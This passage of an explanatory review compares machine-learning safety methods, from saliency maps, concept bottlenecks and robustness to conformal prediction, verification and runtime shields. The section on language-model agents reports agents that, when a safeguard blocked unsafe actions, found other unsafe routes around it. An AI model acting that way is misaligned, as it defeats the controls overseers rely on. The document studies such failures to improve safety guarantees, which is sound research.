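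*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps would not show that the method is flawed. The paper therefore combined two objects in each image and trained networks to label the image by only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained networks differed visibly from those for a random network. The paper concludes that the checks give no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

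This reply weakens the case against guided backpropagation but not the case for testing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the checks a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method can pass them and still give misleading explanations. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some maps change when the input is transformed in a way that doesn't affect the model. They still consider such methods useful for triage and debugging.

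None of these tests measures whether explanations help people catch errors. A map could depend on the network as it should and still reassure a radiologist about a wrong diagnosis, for example by highlighting the lung in which the network has mistaken a scar for pneumonia. To find out, a hospital would have to compare how many of the network's mistakes radiologists notice, and how many of its correct answers they overrule, with and without the map.

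### An explanation is not the rule that decides

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) classifies interpretable models as inherently safe design, an older safety engineering term for removing a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship contains no hydrogen. People can read these models and remove quirks learned from the data before anyone uses them. The resulting model may be less accurate on data like its training data, but its behavior on other data is less uncertain.

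Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that explaining and repairing an unreadable model afterwards does not achieve this, because the explanation is not the rule that makes the predictions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin developed the best-known version of this argument in 2019. If an explanation agreed with the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which ones.

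The cases where a simple rule and the X-ray network disagree may be the ones that matter. Suppose the rule agrees with the network on 950 of 1,000 patients, and the network gets 50 patients wrong. All 50 errors could be among the patients on whom the two disagree. The rule would then reproduce none of the network's errors, despite agreeing with it on 95% of patients.

Defenders of post-hoc methods could reply that an inexact explanation can still expose a fault. The Shapley values above would lead a developer to cover the mark and run the network again, and this test does not depend on the explanation being complete. This reply is compatible with Varshney and Alemzadeh's argument that post-hoc explanations do not make a design *inherently* safe, since they could still help as one check among others.

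Another reply is that readable rules work for only some data. A risk score based on age, temperature and blood pressure can fit on a card, and Rudin doubts that a black box is much more accurate for such data. But even a simple weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in an X-ray would be unreadable, so designers of interpretable image models have to decide what people will read instead of pixels.

Finally, people can misread a model or overlook a fault in it, so readability removes a hazard only if someone finds it. This is also true of post-hoc explanations, which can also be wrong themselves. Varshney and Rudin are persuasive when an accurate readable model exists. Otherwise, the choice is between an unreadable model with fallible checks and no model at all.

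### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes people's own concepts the intermediate step:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

One network, *g*, estimates concepts that radiologists have labelled in the training images, such as "hazy opacity" or "fluid around the lung". A simple second step, *f*, computes the diagnosis from these estimates alone. Suppose *g* gives an opacity of 0.9 and fluid of 0.2, and *f* computes *z* = 3 × opacity + 1 × fluid − 2. Then *z* is 0.9, which a sigmoid converts to a score of 0.71. A radiologist who recognises the opacity as an old scar can set it to 0, which lowers the score to 0.14. The correction changes the score because the concepts that explain the diagnosis are also the inputs used to compute it.

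This is only true of the second step, though. The network that turns pixels into concepts is as hard to interpret as any other, and it may have learned to predict opacity whenever the image contains the portable mark.

The bottleneck also reduces accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. If 70% of the patients with a certain combination of concepts have pneumonia, the best model with this bottleneck is wrong about 30% of them, even if the images contain other signs that would show which patients have it. Barez and colleagues describe newer versions that let extra information through alongside the concepts. These recover the accuracy, but people cannot interpret the extra information, so the model's decisions are only partly interpretable.

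### Sparse transformers

Other designs simplify the network's structure without fixing the concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most parameters to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each parameter matrix. In the sparsest models, only about 1 parameter in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

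They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping performance at a set level, by fixing each removed part at its average activation. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

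The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another records which kind of mark opened it. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day manually interpreting each one.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero parameters in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

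Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. They had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and they do not expect sparse models to match the leading ones. They propose instead training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and translating between the two. In early tests, changing how the sparse model represented the kind of quotation mark made the dense model more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. But the dense model still makes the decisions and the sparse model is a separate account of it, so Rudin's objection applies here too.

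### Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

In their 2022 survey, Könighofer and colleagues group interpretability with robustness but don't give a reason. One robustness method they list, removing non-robust features from the training data, suggests a connection.

The idea comes from a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. Let the label *y* be 1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy, and let a feature *f* be any number computed from the image. The feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and *robustly useful* if this remains true after the worst permitted alteration δ:

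$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose the X-ray network can use either a faint texture spread across the whole image or a hazy patch in one lung. Both features are averages over pixels, so an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can shift either one by at most 0.03. If both follow bell curves, invented values might look like this:

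| Feature | Average (pneumonia / healthy) | Standard deviation | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint texture | 0.02 / −0.02 | 0.01 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| Hazy patch | 0.40 / −0.40 | 0.30 | 90.9% | 89.1% |

Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so the network will rely more on the texture, which no radiologist can see. Adversarial training makes the texture misleading, so the network shifts towards the patch, which radiologists also use. Although the method is meant only to improve robustness, it also makes the reasons for the network's decisions easier to understand.

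Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by removing non-robust features from a set of training photographs. They first trained a robust network. Then, for each photograph, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the network's internal activations matched those for the photograph. The resulting image kept the features that the robust network used, while any other features came from the unrelated image and had no connection with the label. A new network trained on these images by the standard method was fairly robust, although its training included no adversarial examples. This result supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because a robust network was used to produce the images and may have transferred its robustness in some other way.

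In a second experiment, the researchers altered photographs slightly so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. To a person, every label was false. Networks trained on these images still classified ordinary photographs correctly, so the invisible alterations must have contained real information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this surprising result among the facts that any theory of adversarial examples must explain.

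Robust training also changes the saliency maps. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) cites Tsipras and colleagues (2019) and several later papers, which found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow patterns that are meaningful to people. The example with two features suggests why. The gradient shows what the network is sensitive to, so it highlights scattered pixels if the network relies on the texture and one part of the lung if it relies on the patch.

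However, a feature can be robust without making medical sense. The portable mark is large and bright, so an attacker limited to small changes cannot remove it. Adversarial training would therefore leave the shortcut in place, or even strengthen it by removing the competing texture. The saliency map would be easy to read, but it would highlight the mark in the corner of the image.

### Superposition as a shared cause

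Recent work examines whether superposition makes networks both hard to interpret and easy to fool. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and individual neurons are hard to interpret. In the earlier layer with two neurons, the directions for the mark, the patch and the pacemaker each overlap by −0.5 with the other two. In an image with only a patch, the patch reading is 1. An attacker who adds faint traces of the mark and the pacemaker, each at a strength of 0.4, lowers this reading to 0.6 without changing the patch. If each feature had its own neuron, the traces would not affect the reading.

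*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in very small networks, but was cautious about applying this to real ones. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also compared versions of ResNet18, a real network that classifies photographs, trained against attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351.

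Gorton and Lewis suggest that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, research on interpretability and research on robustness have much the same goal. They admit that their evidence from ResNet18 is indirect, because nobody can yet change the amount of superposition in a real network to see the effect. Reconstruction error is also an uncertain measure of superposition. For example, a robust network's activations might vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct however the features are arranged.

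Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition by making networks classify inputs through a narrow layer. In an artificial task where the layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and the changes they made to the inputs closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between classes. In image classifiers for the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, the researchers measured how well these overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. Superposition is therefore enough to cause vulnerability, but it is not the only cause, because attacks on the image classifiers still succeeded with ten dimensions.

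They also found that stronger weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters, squeezed the network's activations into fewer dimensions and raised the same correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that regularisation may therefore create weaknesses, although the survey lists it as a way to improve robustness. This remains only a possibility, because a higher correlation shows that attacks exploit the overlaps more but doesn't show that more attacks succeed.

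Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with the theory of non-robust features. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones, while ordinary training dropped none in some settings. This result is less surprising given that the strong features were 30 times as large, so failing to reconstruct a weak feature raised the network's loss by up to 900 times less than failing to reconstruct a strong one. Elimadi leaves open whether real networks become easier to interpret when superposition decreases.

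### Readable but fragile, robust but unreadable

A decision rule can be easy to understand but still fragile. For example, a new scanner that brightens every image by 0.05 would make the rule "report pneumonia if the average brightness of the lungs exceeds 0.60" unreliable.

Gao and colleagues found a less trivial case in one of their sparse models, which had to close a list in Python with either one bracket or two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. If the same list is 40 tokens long, the signal falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list cause the opposite error. The researchers predicted both errors by reading the circuit and then confirmed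 them. Long lists also caused the error in dense models of similar ability, so sparsity had revealed the weakness rather than caused it.

It is also easy to build robust models that nobody can interpret. Randomised smoothing, one of the defences that Gorton and Lewis list, runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, so small alterations rarely change the result. The procedure works with any network that tolerates noise, however obscure its computation, and thousands of its outputs are no easier to explain than one. Similarly, the high robust accuracy of the leading network on RobustBench is no evidence that anyone understands it.

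A simple construction suggests that these cases are not exceptions to a deeper rule. Suppose one neuron responds only to the mark and another only to the patch. A developer rotates the two activations by 45 degrees and has the next layer rotate them back before using them. Both neurons now respond to both features, so nobody can interpret either one alone. The network still gives the same output for every image, including adversarial ones, so its robustness is unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues also prove that models whose features differ only by a rotation have the same optimal attacks.

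Robustness depends only on which outputs a model gives for which inputs. Interpretability also depends on how the model computes those outputs and on what the people interpreting it know, since a feature that is obvious to a radiologist may mean nothing to a programmer. The two are therefore different properties, although they are correlated. Adversarial training plausibly contributes to the correlation, because it discourages models from using faint features that people cannot see and seems to reduce overlap between the features that remain. The strength of the correlation in large networks is unknown.

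The survey's third group combines two properties, robustness and interpretability, that some methods improve together. Classifying methods by target separates them. Adversarial training acts on the trained model, Shapley values and saliency maps give people information about a decision, and concept bottlenecks and sparse transformers change the architecture. A hospital that wants a network to be both robust and interpretable has to test for each property, because a network can do well on one and fail completely on the other.

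## Which methods give guarantees

Könighofer and colleagues judge that the methods in their three groups give neither strict nor probabilistic safety guarantees, and can often reveal failures but not rule them out. Verifying a network's robustness, which is on their list, seems to contradict this, because a proof does rule failures out. Whether the judgement holds depends on what counts as a guarantee.

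A guarantee consists of a statement, the assumptions under which it is true, and the cases it covers. Even ordinary testing can provide one. If the X-ray network makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen images, the hospital can be 95% confident that the network's error rate is below 0.3%. This guarantee assumes that later images come from the same source, and it covers the average over many patients, not any particular patient. It does not apply to a knee X-ray, which breaks the assumption.

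### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the hospital accepts an error rate of 10% and has 99 labelled X-rays that it did not use for training:

1. It gives each of the 99 images a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a threshold. With *n* images and an error rate α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
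3. For a new X-ray, it computes this score for every possible label and keeps the labels whose score does not exceed the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image that the network rates as 86% pneumonia gets only the label "pneumonia", while an image rated at 50% gets both labels and goes to a radiologist.

The guarantee requires the 99 old cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the correct label only if the rank is above 90, which has a probability of 10%. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the network. A poor network produces more sets with both labels, but no more than 10% of the sets miss the correct label.

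The same argument applies to outlier detection. If a detector rejects images whose familiarity score is lower than almost all scores in a held-out set, the hospital can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. It gets no guarantee about the share of knee images the detector catches, because the held-out set contains none.

The 10% is an average over all patients. If a tenth of the images are portable X-rays, the sets could miss the correct label for every one of them and for no other image, and the guarantee would still hold. The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true error rate for the hospital's particular threshold typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points.

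A new scanner breaks exchangeability. The knee image with a score of 0.99995 gets the prediction set "pneumonia". The January rise in pneumonia is a label shift, which also breaks exchangeability, but the hospital can prepare for it by choosing one threshold from pneumonia cases and another from healthy ones. The error rate for each diagnosis then depends only on how patients with that diagnosis look on an X-ray, and label shift doesn't change that.

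### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, can guarantee that small enough changes do not alter the result. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network chooses the most common class with probability *p_A* and the next most common with probability *p_B*. The vote then stays the same under any change to the image smaller than

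$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

Among networks with the same probabilities, the easiest to fool is one that separates the two classes with a flat boundary. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the pneumonia side, that boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.64. An attacker has to move the image at least that far to tie the vote.

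In practice, the hospital has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the hospital can be 99.9% confident only that *p_A* is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23.

A radius of 0.64 is too small to cover even a change of one grey level in every pixel of an X-ray, which amounts to 0.88. A new scanner that brightens the image by 25 levels changes it by about 22. More noise increases the radius, but it also hides faint patches and makes the network less accurate. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same. If the network labels a knee X-ray as pneumonia in nearly every noisy copy, the wrong diagnosis gets a large certified radius.

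### Formal verification of networks

A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, for example that the pneumonia score stays above 0.5 if no pixel changes by more than one grey level. There are too many such images to test one by one, so the verifier computes bounds on the score that hold for all of them.

An engineer wants to prove that a network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network has one input *x* between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of two neurons, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation bounds the output by 2, which is too weak. The verifier then splits the input range at zero. If *x* ≥ 0, the second neuron is 0, and if *x* ≤ 0, the first neuron is 0. The output is therefore at most 1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

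This procedure, branch and bound, can become extremely slow. Each neuron that may be on or off in the region can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Mohseni and colleagues note that verifying deep networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every problem. They consider complete verification infeasible for images and video.

Verifiers can now handle many smaller regions around single images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

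| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

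The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems involve changing only one pixel. The transformers are tiny but harder to verify because they use more complicated operations. The transformer and CIFAR-100 problems also exclude the easiest cases, so the tools would do better on a random sample of images.

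Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition, trained to make proofs easier, classifies 57.19% of ordinary images correctly. For 35.49% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network stays correct if no colour value changes by more than 8/255. The best network on RobustBench reaches 73.71% at the same limit, but that figure was measured only against known attacks, while a correct proof covers every attack within the limit.

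Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. ACT came tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The competition accepts such a claim unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. Readers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the method is better or faulty. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another weak point, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds its numbers.

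Guarantees are mostly unavailable for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to verify that GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would predict the same next word under small changes to its numerical representation of the text. At one size of change, it certified 54% of 50 samples, but some certificates in the tests were wrong. Widening a safety margin removed all the known errors and reduced the share of samples certified to 40%. The researchers chose the margin by testing, so the result is weaker than a proof.

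A proof can also be correct but cover the wrong property. The sentence benchmark covers requests to medical chatbots and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. Its designers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. A proof for the box covers all these rewordings, but not rewordings that fall outside it. A counterexample may also be a point in the box that no sentence would produce. Proofs about the aircraft networks are easier to interpret because the networks' five inputs directly describe the state of the aircraft.

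### Shields

Runtime enforcement targets a system's decisions. Könighofer and colleagues survey it mainly for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A *shield* keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions, both during training and afterwards. Engineers build one as follows:

1. They write a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It can be as simple as "two robots never collide", or include deadlines, such as a second signal that must follow the first within five steps.
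2. They build a model of the environment with its states, the agent's actions and every possible response. The model needs to include only what matters for safety.
3. A program treats the model as a *safety game* between the agent and the environment. It marks every state that violates the specification. It then marks every state in which each of the agent's actions could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more.
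4. In each unmarked state, the shield allows only the actions after which every possible response leads to another unmarked state.

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines it as a function that assigns a set of actions to each state. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

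Suppose a hospital's delivery robot is five free cells away from an automatic door that may or may not open. It moves two cells per step and can change its speed by one cell per step. If it speeds up to three, two free cells remain. Even if it then brakes fully, it moves two cells in the next step and one in the step after, hitting the door if it is still closed. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration two steps before the collision. A monitor that intervened only when the next move would hit the door would be too late. If the robot keeps its speed at two, three cells remain and it can stop in time, so the shield allows this.

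The guarantee holds for any agent, however badly trained, because the safety game accounts for every allowed action the agent could choose. Within the model, the robot can never hit the door.

### Shields that allow some risk

Strict safety is often impossible. If the robot's brakes fail once in a million attempts, every movement towards the door carries some risk, so a strict shield would have to block every one. Jansen and colleagues therefore introduced *probabilistic shields* in 2020, which compute the probability that each action will lead to a violation and block only those that are too risky.

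Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total. An agent that takes a 1% risk in each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one accident. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that standard probabilistic shields consequently do not guarantee the stated level of safety. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.)

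They also prove that no shield can keep every agent within a risk limit without sometimes interfering with agents that already meet it. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe action and an unsafe one that certainly causes an accident, and the limit is 50%. An agent that takes the unsafe action only in the left room meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that never interfered with either agent would have to allow the unsafe action in both rooms, so an agent that takes it in both would always have an accident. The shield cannot prevent this by observing the robot, because it sees what happens in only one room.

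Heck and colleagues propose shields that do guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit. The simplest uses worst-case assumptions about situations it has not observed, and in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a strict shield would. Another kind starts strict and gradually permits more histories of states and actions, as long as the total risk stays within this limit. It blocks much less, but may need a very large collection of these histories.

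### Shields without a complete model

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) built shields for old video games, for which no complete models exist. They wrote 43 safety properties for 31 games, then took agents trained with five well-known algorithms and tested them from every possible random start. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent.

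Their shields used the game program itself to look a few steps ahead and blocked actions that would lead to a violation within those steps. Looking three steps ahead fixed all the violated properties that the researchers considered simple. Könighofer and colleagues report that these were the safest Atari agents available at the time. The guarantee is weaker than that of a safety game, because a shield with a short horizon can let the agent enter a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. For the delivery robot, three steps is the shortest horizon at which a shield would detect the collision and block the acceleration.

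Other researchers generate the model automatically. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds, including one in which the agent has a 0.1 probability of slipping towards lava. A program converts the simulated world into a formal model, computes the risk of every action once before training, then hides the unsafe actions from the agent. Shields become more practical because users never have to write or read the model, but they are still no more accurate than the simulator.

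### When the model or the specification is wrong

The main objection to shields is that their guarantees hold only if the model and specification are correct. If the hospital floor is wet and the robot needs one more cell to stop than the model assumes, the shield may allow an action that causes a collision. If the robot relies on a learned camera system to locate the door and that system misses it, the shield will apply its rules correctly but to the wrong state.

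Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that simplified models can be incorrect for complex applications, that safety is hard to define mathematically when a robot has to touch a person, and that nobody can guarantee even the first step in a completely unknown environment.

Defenders can reply that the assumptions are at least explicit, so engineers can test them. For example, they can measure braking distances on a wet floor and use the longest one in the model. The shield will then block more actions than necessary on a dry floor, but it will be safe on both.

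Engineers can also learn the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the environment's transition probabilities from samples and builds the shield for a range of models that contains the true one with a chosen confidence. A shield built on only the single most likely model often earned high rewards, but had no guarantee and could lead to unsafe behaviour. The method still needs to know in advance which transitions are possible, or a minimum probability for those that are, because otherwise no number of attempts could rule out a rare event such as a brake failure. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, one that never appears in 459 attempts can be ruled out with 99% confidence.

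*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of future risk, called a backup critic, instead of an explicit model. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and its theory covers only environments without randomness. A developer who uses it still has to trust a learned component, which a shield was supposed to make unnecessary.

The reply is convincing for robots and other machines whose relevant behaviour engineers can measure. It does not help much with the X-ray network. A shield could stop the network from scoring children's images, because each patient's record includes their age. But it could not ensure that the network reports pneumonia only in patients who have it, because checking this would require the diagnosis the network is supposed to provide.

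### Language-model agents

Developers now turn language models into agents by giving them tools to send messages, change files or make payments. A shield could in principle control these agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of such agents and found no system that guarantees the safety of a complete task.

The first difficulty is the specification. People state safety rules in ordinary language, and a language model can translate them into a formal language. These translations usually have correct syntax, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. For example, if the rule is that a user must log in before opening a patient's record, a faulty translation might require only that a login follows each opening at some point. A verifier would then approve a plan in which the agent opens the record first and logs in afterwards.

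Enforcement works better for single actions than for whole tasks. In a study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. In a study of agents that handled customer transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Probabilistic shields have a similar problem, because limits on single actions do not add up to a limit on the whole. Dantas and colleagues rate seven of their nine main conclusions at the lowest level of certainty, and the finding about blocked actions rests on one study, so later work may produce very different figures.

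### A corrected version of the claim

The survey is right that most of the methods it lists give no guarantees. Dropout, ensembles, adversarial training and saliency maps guarantee nothing by themselves, and testing a network that uses them can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain. But the survey's denial of even probabilistic guarantees is too broad, because conformal prediction limits how often a set of answers misses the right one, and randomised smoothing and formal verification can rule out a specified kind of failure near a given input.

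Runtime enforcement also differs less from the three groups of methods than the survey suggests, because a shield too depends on assumptions and guarantees safety only as far as its model and specification are correct. Its advantage is that it covers whole sequences of actions by any agent. It would be more accurate to say that no method in the three groups guarantees that a system is safe in its real environment, although some guarantee narrower properties under stated assumptions.

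## Other classifications of the same methods

Sorting methods by their guarantees would group randomised smoothing with shields, although the first protects an image classifier and the second controls a robot. Researchers have also sorted safety methods by how engineers deal with a hazard, by research problem and by the stage at which a method prevents harm. The choice of scheme matters most when a developer uses the categories to find missing protections.

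### What each scheme sorts by

Varshney took four strategies from safety engineering, which differ in how engineers deal with a hazard:

- *Inherently safe design* removes the hazard. In machine learning, this means using a model that people can read, or leaving out inputs that do not cause the outcome.
- *Safety reserves* leave a margin, as when engineers build a bridge to carry three times its expected load.
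- *Safe fail* keeps the system safe when it cannot do its job. A network can decline to answer and pass the case to a person.
- *Procedural safeguards* surround the system with measures such as audits, training and warnings.

For a learned system, a safety reserve is a margin against something the developer does not know. Let θ be the unknown, such as which scanner the hospital will use. *R(h, θ)* is the expected error of network *h* under θ, and *R\*(θ)* is the error of the best network for that θ. The developer then looks for the network with the smallest worst-case excess:

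$$\min_h\max_\theta\big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)$$

Suppose the best networks err on 3% of images from the old scanner and 6% from the new one. Network A errs on 3% and 15%, so its largest excess is nine percentage points. Network B errs on 5% and 8%, so its largest excess is two points. The formula selects B, even though A is better on the old scanner.

Mohseni and colleagues sorted about 300 papers into three strategies. Inherently safe design covers transparency, formal specification and verification. Performance and robustness covers improvements to data, training and architecture. Runtime error detection covers uncertainty estimates and the detection of outliers and attacks. They add safety-oriented design of human-AI interaction as a procedural safeguard, so their scheme corresponds closely to Varshney's.

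*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) is a broader survey by some forty researchers from carmakers, suppliers, universities and research institutes. It groups the methods into nine chapters on dataset optimisation, robust training, adversarial attacks, interpretability, uncertainty, aggregation, verification, architecture and model compression. The chapters follow no single principle of division. "Architecture" names the part engineers change, "uncertainty" names what they want to know, and "verification" names an activity.

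Hendrycks and colleagues base their classification on four unsolved problems, which Mohseni and colleagues list as robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. Alignment means steering a system towards the goals its designers intend, and external safety concerns dangers in how people deploy it.

Safety researchers who work on general-purpose AI often classify methods by stage of defence instead. The stages are assessing risks, developing the system, controlling it in use, and preparing society for failures that the earlier stages don't prevent.

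Engineers can also sort methods by how much access to the network they need. Houben and colleagues make this distinction for methods that approximate a network with a simpler model, some of which need the network's internals while others need only its outputs. The distinction matters to a hospital that sends its X-rays to a vendor's server and gets back only scores. The hospital cannot monitor activations or retrain the network, but it can check the images before sending them, or cover the portable mark and compare the scores with and without it.

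### Eight methods under six schemes

The table starts with the groups in the 2022 survey. The other columns follow Varshney's strategies, the three strategies of Mohseni and colleagues, the chapters of Houben and colleagues, the four problems of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the stages of defence. Where a scheme does not name a method, the method's placement is inferred from the scheme's definitions. This applies to most of Varshney's column, the last two columns and the row for concept bottlenecks.

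| Method | 2022 survey | Response to hazard | Safety strategy | Survey chapter | Research problem | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Understanding | Safe fail | Runtime error detection | Aggregation | Monitoring | Control |
| Temperature scaling | Outlier detection | Safe fail | Runtime error detection | Uncertainty | Monitoring | Control |
| Activation monitor | Outlier detection | Safe fail | Runtime error detection | Uncertainty | Monitoring | Control |
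| Data augmentation | Robust and interpretable | Safety reserves | Performance and robustness | Dataset optimisation | Robustness | Development |
| Adversarial training | Robust and interpretable | Safety reserves | Performance and robustness | Adversarial attacks | Robustness | Development |
| Concept bottleneck | Robust and interpretable | Inherently safe design | Inherently safe design | Interpretability | Monitoring | Development |
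| Saliency map | Robust and interpretable | Procedural safeguard | Inherently safe design | Interpretability | Monitoring | Control |
| Formal verification | Robust and interpretable | No clear place | Inherently safe design | Verification | Robustness | Development |

The schemes classify deep ensembles differently because an ensemble has several uses. Könighofer and colleagues list it as a way to learn how uncertain a system is. Mohseni and colleagues focus on the next step, in which the system withholds a doubtful answer. Houben and colleagues classify it by its construction, as a combination of several outputs, and so separate it from Monte Carlo dropout, which they discuss under uncertainty. They acknowledge that methods like Monte Carlo dropout can count as implicit ensembles. A hospital that averaged the five scores only to get a more accurate diagnosis would be using the ensemble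 to improve performance, and aggregation is the only placement in the table that fits this use.

Temperature scaling is in the outlier group of the 2022 survey because some detectors use it to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Mohseni et al. and Houben et al. discuss it as a way to correct a network's confidence, which is what Guo et al. proposed it for. Whether it belongs under control is debatable, since developers choose the temperature before anyone uses the network.

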